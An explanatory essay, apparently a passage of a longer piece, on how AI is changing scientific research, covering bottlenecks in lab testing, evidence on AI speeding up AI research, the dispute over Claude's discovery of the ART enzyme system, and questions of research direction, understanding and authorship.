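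Sticking to a target is also only the first step towards a drug. A candidate must then be stable enough to manufacture, have the right effect in living cells, and prove safe and effective in animals and people. Adaptyv expects every step to be harder than the one before. If finding the first molecule takes six months of a ten-year project, finding it instantly shortens the project by only 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

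### Waiting and looking things up

Some of the time in a research project goes to work other than thinking or testing, such as processing raw data. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. The model finished both analyses within 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% from the laboratory that had run the sample.

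The laboratory's own report came four days after the first measurement. Yet one instrument takes two or three minutes for a routine run and the other about ten, and the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the analyses. Most of the four days must have been spent waiting for the sample or the chemist to be available. This was a single routine sample, but such delays are familiar to people who work in laboratories. An AI that is always available can remove this sort of delay even if it is no cleverer than the chemist.

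Finding existing data can be slow too. Luebbert, who develops tools for tracking viral outbreaks, tested AI agents on 120 requests for genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. The database's most useful filters work only through clickable menus on its website. The agents' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 91%, depending on the model. One older model, asked three times for the same set of 266 Ebola sequences, returned 106, then 15, then 5. An analysis based on one of these incomplete sets dated the start of the 2014 outbreak to 1922.

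When Luebbert's team gave the agents a program that handles the database reliably, every agent scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. The program affected the scores more than the choice of model did. Luebbert accepts that future models may manage without such tools, but thinks it would be wasteful for each agent to work out the same steps again.

### Crystals on paper

Materials science received large numbers of AI-generated ideas earlier than biology did. In 2023, Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed about 381,000 of them as the most stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but 736 is only about one in 500 of the stable crystals, and the laboratories found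 them without GNoME.

Making the crystals deliberately has proved harder. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, chose 58 target compounds using stability data from Google DeepMind and an older public database. It reported making 41 of them in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. The predictions had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random, and many of these disordered versions were already known.

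Here the robots were fast, and the hard part was identifying what they had made. The A-Lab's software had misread X-ray patterns that an experienced chemist might have questioned. New compounds also have to be useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. GNoME's list of 381,000 candidates is worth having, but it moved most of the work to a later stage.

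### AI research itself

Research on AI should be the easiest experimental science to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. But a new training method may need a large and expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works. AI companies use their own models in their research, so they should be the first to notice any acceleration.

Accounts conflict on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI was writing most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Amdahl's formula would predict little overall speedup if writing code had never been the main delay.

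On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term broadly, as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. AI could help in all these ways without progress being faster than before, particularly if each improvement now takes more work than the last. The situation may also have changed since the report.

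METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found clearer signs of acceleration at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

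Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. The range of 1.3 to 3 is also very wide, running from a useful speedup to a transformation of the company's research.

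METR also measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model finishes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Research has apparently not sped up in proportion, since people still disagree about whether it has sped up at all. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from another test, InnovationEval, and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

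These findings suggest that AI has begun to speed up AI research in at least one company, but by far less than its ability at individual tasks has grown. That gap is hard to explain if the kind of thinking these tests measure was the only thing limiting research.

### Ideas get harder to find

Another reason for the gap may be that progress takes more effort as a field advances. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists examined this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat the rate of progress as a product:

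rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades. But by the time Bloom and colleagues studied this trend, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine too, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole.

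This affects how long a boost from AI would last. Suppose AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in research effort, and productivity falls with each advance rather than with time. Progress is ten times as fast at first, but the easier ideas run out sooner, and productivity first halves after about two years instead of 13. After about 17 years, the field has made 43 years' worth of progress and is back to its original pace. Progress can stay faster only if the research effort keeps growing. With AI it might, since companies can keep adding computers and improving the models.

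Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort cannot show whether thinking or testing has become harder. They convert research spending into an equivalent number of researchers, so a more expensive microscope counts in the same way as a longer search for an idea.

### Institutions as the slow step

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly. They argue that the pace will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on the capabilities themselves. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore want institutions to reform.

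This fits much of the evidence from biology, where Anthropic's models could design proteins in two days but could not shorten the years of trials that follow. It also has some support from history. cpwalker's essay draws on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that the Industrial Revolution led to lasting growth because institutions connected people who studied nature with people who made things. Earlier periods also had inventive people, but the progress from their discoveries tended to fade.

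Mathematics is the obvious exception. Its institutions hardly changed in 2026, yet 32 famous problems were solved. An institutionalist can correctly answer that solving a problem on paper is not yet an effect on the world, but two years ago it would have seemed odd to say that about solving the Riemann hypothesis.

The more practical reply is that people can speed up testing. Adaptyv, which sells automated laboratory services, receives protein sequences over the internet. Its robots make each protein, using cell extracts instead of living cells, and measure how well it binds to its target. The company says somebody with a laptop could now spend a few weeks and a couple of thousand dollars on a design campaign that would recently have occupied a whole laboratory for a year.

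Anthropic's models never received the results of their tests. In the next campaigns, Adaptyv wants the AI to get the results of each round and learn from them before designing the next. With two days for design and two weeks for tests, there would be time for about 23 rounds a year, compared with about nine if design took four weeks. More robots would allow more designs in each round, but not more rounds. King's robot Adam had the same limit, because it had to wait for the yeast to grow however many experiments it started.

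For some questions the wait is much longer. To find out whether a cancer drug helps patients live for another five years, doctors have to wait five years, however many laboratories they have. They can get an answer sooner only if regulators accept an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, as sufficient evidence. An AI might discover which early signs are reliable, but it would need records from patients whom doctors had already followed for years, and regulators would still have to agree.

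## Who chooses the questions and decides what counts as a discovery?

Nobody has the authority to decide what counts as a discovery in the way that regulators decide when a drug has enough evidence to go on sale. Scientists settle the question by arguing, and AI companies have joined in because they want credit for what their models find. In September 2026, Anthropic and several biologists disagreed publicly about whether Claude had discovered anything.

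### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September, Anthropic announced a new biology laboratory and its first result, which concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the scientists gave Claude one instruction, to find new systems built around these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions, without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

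One report came from a detour, when an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a phage wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same arrangement, and looked for earlier papers on it before reporting the find. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

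The company's scientists then tested ART in the laboratory and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. This resembles CRISPR, in which short RNAs guide a protein to its target. But the scientists have not shown that ART's enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs.

Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but Anthropic still called the result a discovery. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes the company's reasons: Claude seemed to be the first to notice the repeats and the extra gene, and the few other systems known to combine such features can all be programmed to cut, copy or paste DNA.

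Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" ART, and that the company wants a new way of doing biology in which agents work with humans "in every step of the process". These statements need not conflict, because the first describes the search and the second describes the laboratory's general approach. Only the search was autonomous. People chose the type of enzyme, reviewed the 19 reports and did the experiments, so the project as a whole was collaborative.

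### The easy part

The biologist Lucas Harrington replied in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

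The history of CRISPR supports him. Biologists took decades to get from noticing its odd repeats to developing a gene-editing tool, and a 2020 Nobel Prize went to two scientists who had developed the tool. ART is still only an odd pattern, and most such patterns will presumably never lead to anything like CRISPR.

Even so, somebody had to notice the repeats before anyone could study them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called ART an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery and thought it deserved further study, according to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). The MIT Technology Review article also accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is real scientific work. It argues against asking whether Claude itself made a discovery, because that question allows only two verdicts, breakthrough or failure.

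If nobody had seen the pattern before, Claude made a discovery in the modest sense that a naturalist discovers a beetle. It is not a breakthrough, because the pattern has not yet changed what biologists believe or can do. Anthropic was open about not knowing what ART does, but comparing it to CRISPR in the headline encouraged people to expect more.

### Who saw it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had already found the pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described it in unpublished doctoral work. Mestre told the New York Times that his team had worked on ART and related molecules for four years and had regularly used Claude in its research for the last three. He wondered whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from what his team had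 told it.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see those conversations. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) summarizes both sides of the New York Times story. Despite Anthropic's reply, Mestre has stopped using Claude.

Both sides could be right. If Mestre's team saw the pattern first and nothing about it reached Claude, ART is a multiple discovery of the kind Merton collected, and the AI brought its publication forward by perhaps a year or two. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude did not need help. The session transcripts show the agent examining the sequence directly, and the researchers identified signals inside the model that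 respond to repeated DNA. This shows that Claude could spot the repeats for itself, but something in its training may still have made it more likely to look there, and outsiders cannot check the training data.

The dispute also reveals a practical problem with collaboration. An AI is more useful to scientists who tell it about their unpublished results and failures, but they will not share these if they fear the company behind it may become a competitor. Anthropic now sells Claude to biologists and runs a biology laboratory, so even a firm denial may not reassure all of them.

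### Does AI narrow the range of questions?

In the search that found ART, scientists chose the question, but the tools available may have affected their choice. A study in *Nature* in 2026 by Qianyue Hao and colleagues looked for this kind of effect across the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which of 41.3 million papers had used AI, and checked its judgements against those of experts. Bisht and colleagues cite the main results:

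| Measure | Difference associated with using AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Range of topics studied | 4.63% smaller |
| Scientists' engagement with one another's work | 22% lower |

Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that each paper by an AI user got about 1.6 times as many citations. AI therefore seems to be good for a scientist's career even if it is less good for the variety of science. Kitcher's chemists faced a similar conflict between what suited each of them and what suited the group.

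AI may not have caused any of this, since scientists who were already productive, or who had more money and larger laboratories, may have taken up AI sooner. The 4.63% narrowing is also small, and it compares the spread of topics in AI-assisted papers with that in other papers, not the share of topics that science as a whole has abandoned. If AI users write three times as many papers, they could together cover more topics than before while still crowding into popular areas.

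The study provides little evidence about the agents that now carry out whole projects, because most of its papers predate them. When those papers were written, using AI usually meant training a program on a large set of data. Researchers could do that only where the data existed, which may be the main reason for the narrowing. The study's method would also miss a scientist who asked a chatbot what to study and then did the work by hand, because the abstract would probably not mention the chatbot.

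Newer agents could have the opposite effect. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open mathematical problems, many of which must have had hardly anyone working on them. When each attempt costs little, obscure questions no longer have to compete with famous ones for an expert's time. However, people had already written down those problems. If scientists also ask AI for new questions, many of them will probably get similar suggestions, because different models produce similar hypotheses.

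### The pull of what can be measured

Bisht and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards problems with numerical answers. They compare this to the McNamara fallacy, named after the American defence secretary during the Vietnam War. People who commit it measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest, and eventually believe that the rest does not exist. This is likely with AI because developers train and test it with scores, so it is hard to give it a question that has no score.

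Their example is again the search for solid battery materials. The program MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property a scientist specifies, such as letting ions through quickly. But a good battery material must also stay stable where it touches the other parts, be cheap to manufacture in bulk, and ideally be recyclable. Somebody has to decide which of these requirements is limiting progress on batteries. If researchers choose ion flow because the program handles it well, they may end up with thousands of materials that conduct ions very well but that factories can't use.

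Bisht and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking what a tool can do and asking what a field needs. They say that AI in science is currently used "almost entirely" in the first way, though they offer no count. Human scientists also choose questions to suit their equipment, and biologists have studied fruit flies for a century partly because the flies are easy to keep. The concern is that AI could strengthen this habit by making measurable questions much faster to answer than others.

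ART partly fits the criticism and partly answers it. Anthropic's team chose a kind of research for which billions of sequences were already available. But Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary software for searching such databases looks only for features specified in advance, so it misses unexpected oddities. The agent noticed the repeats although its instructions didn't mention them. An agent working on a measurable problem can therefore find something that nobody had thought to look for.

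### Solutions and understanding

Mathematicians have a similar complaint about how their best problems are used. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

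Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the distinction. Hardly anyone needed to know whether it was true, but the problem was valuable because it gave Wiles a reason to prove a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms that is useful far beyond Fermat's equation. If a machine had produced a proof in 1980 that nobody could follow, mathematicians would have known the answer but might have had one less reason to prove the connection.

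A solution gives people something new to understand. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, mathematicians simplified the proof within weeks, improved the result and learned that class field towers matter for points on a flat surface. Without the model, they might have kept believing the conjecture for decades. People who use mathematics may also need an answer more than an explanation, and this is even more true of patients waiting for a drug.

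This reply works well for a single striking proof, but less well when a company releases hundreds of results at once, because few of them will get that kind of attention. Companies also have a commercial reason to choose famous problems. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had solved a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, and *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* mentions a later Scientific American article about whether it was the problem that mathematicians cared about most. But human mathematicians created the prizes and the lists of famous problems, and have long used them to judge one another.

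The natural sciences have had useful answers without explanations for longer. The physicist and astrobiologist Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but does not explain the physics of how they fold. It works for proteins made of the 20 or so amino acids found in living things, but needs more data for the hundreds of others found in meteorites. A theory of folding might cover those too. Understanding therefore has practical value, because it lets people predict cases they have not yet seen.

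### Can a machine aim at understanding?

If understanding is the goal, developers could try to build AI systems that pursue it directly. Krenn and Champion (2026) propose in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that philosophers and scientists work together to turn aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into quantities a computer can calculate.

Krenn and Champion start from a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. The definition does not mention human feelings, so it could in principle apply to a machine. But the condition about exact calculation is hard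 to apply to computers, because they work by calculating. Krenn and Champion therefore prefer to test whether a machine can teach its understanding to somebody else, though they admit that such a test is too slow to use on a large scale.

Even so, Krenn's own work in physics shows that the definition can be useful. His programs had designed quantum experiments that no physicist had thought of, but people usually needed weeks to work out why a design succeeded. In 2021 his team introduced an algorithm called Theseus, which draws each experiment as a simple network and removes every unnecessary part. In one case, the physicists saw immediately why the solution worked and extended it to a more complicated kind of experiment. Theseus did not have to understand anything itself to produce answers in a form that people could understand. Developers could also require this form of answer from AI systems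 in other fields.

Computer scientists already have ways to measure some of the other aims:

| Aim | What a computer can measure | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How badly the system predicts the results of its own actions | Random noise is also unpredictable, and studying it teaches nothing |
| Surprise | How much an observation changes the system's beliefs | Whether the beliefs were important |
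| Novelty | How far an idea is from existing ones on a map of concepts | A tiny change can have large consequences |
| Interest | Ratings by scientists | Why they find an idea interesting |

Rewarding curiosity has worked surprisingly well in computer games, where programs trained this way learned to play many games without ever seeing the score. Surprise has a more exact definition. For a set of competing theories, it is the sum, over all of them, of

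new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a system considers two theories equally likely, and an experiment changes this to 90% and 10%. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. If the experiment changes nothing, the surprise is zero. This measure is better than one based on how improbable an observation was. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but somebody who already knows that the coin is fair learns nothing from it.

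A system could still score highly for the wrong reasons. If it began with foolish beliefs, it would be surprised constantly as it corrected them, and if it counted the grains of sand in a thousand jars, it would keep learning things that nobody wanted to know. To avoid this, it would need some idea of what is interesting, which is the hardest of these aims to define. Krenn's team collected over 4,000 ratings of AI-generated ideas from more than a hundred research group leaders, but still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. An AI could learn to predict such ratings without an explanation, but it would then be learning the current tastes of senior scientists, who might well have given continental drift a low rating.

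Machines can pursue rough versions of these aims, and the versions will probably improve. For now, people still have to decide which surprising results matter, and they disagree about that too.

### Who signs the paper?

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed that AI had contributed, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). There is no agreed way to credit these contributions. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

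Anthropic does not do so everywhere. The preprint on ART has the words "Autonomous AI agents discover" in its title, but its six listed authors are all humans who set the agents to work. The company may simply have been following the customs of biology, but it is odd to credit the agents in the title and leave them out of the author list.

The main argument for naming only humans as authors is that authors must answer for what they publish. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and objects to calling them scientists at all. On this view, scientists who use an agent must supervise it carefully, disclose accurately what it did, and deal with any questions or concerns about the work.

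An AI can already explain a proof or correct a mistake, sometimes better than its human co-authors could. But it has no career to lose if it invents data, and its maker may withdraw the model before anyone finds the error. OpenAI's practice makes some sense because a company can at least be held to account, and OpenAI did withdraw or repair some of the proofs it released in October. However, readers cannot tell from a company's name which people checked the work.

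Human authorship does not always meet this standard either. The gravitational-wave paper had about a thousand authors, and few of them could have answered for all of it, though each could presumably answer for a part. A more serious difficulty is that responsibility and credit can now belong to different parties. Khanna, Putterman and Song said that AI had generated the main ideas of their algorithm for spanning trees. They are the right people to answer for the algorithm because they verified it, but somebody who saw only their names would conclude that the ideas were theirs.

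The simplest solution is for the author list to name only the people who answer for the work, and for a separate record of contributions, like the one King proposes, to give the credit. Existing disclosures are too vague to serve as that record. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) notes that journals ask scientists whether they used AI but not which choices it affected, even though AI now helps some scientists decide what to study. He wants researchers to keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them.

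For ART, such a record could show who decided to look at reverse transcriptases and why the scientists picked that report from the 19. It could not show whether Mestre's conversations had influenced Claude, because any influence would have come earlier, during training. To settle that, Anthropic would have to let an independent person search the training data for his team's work.
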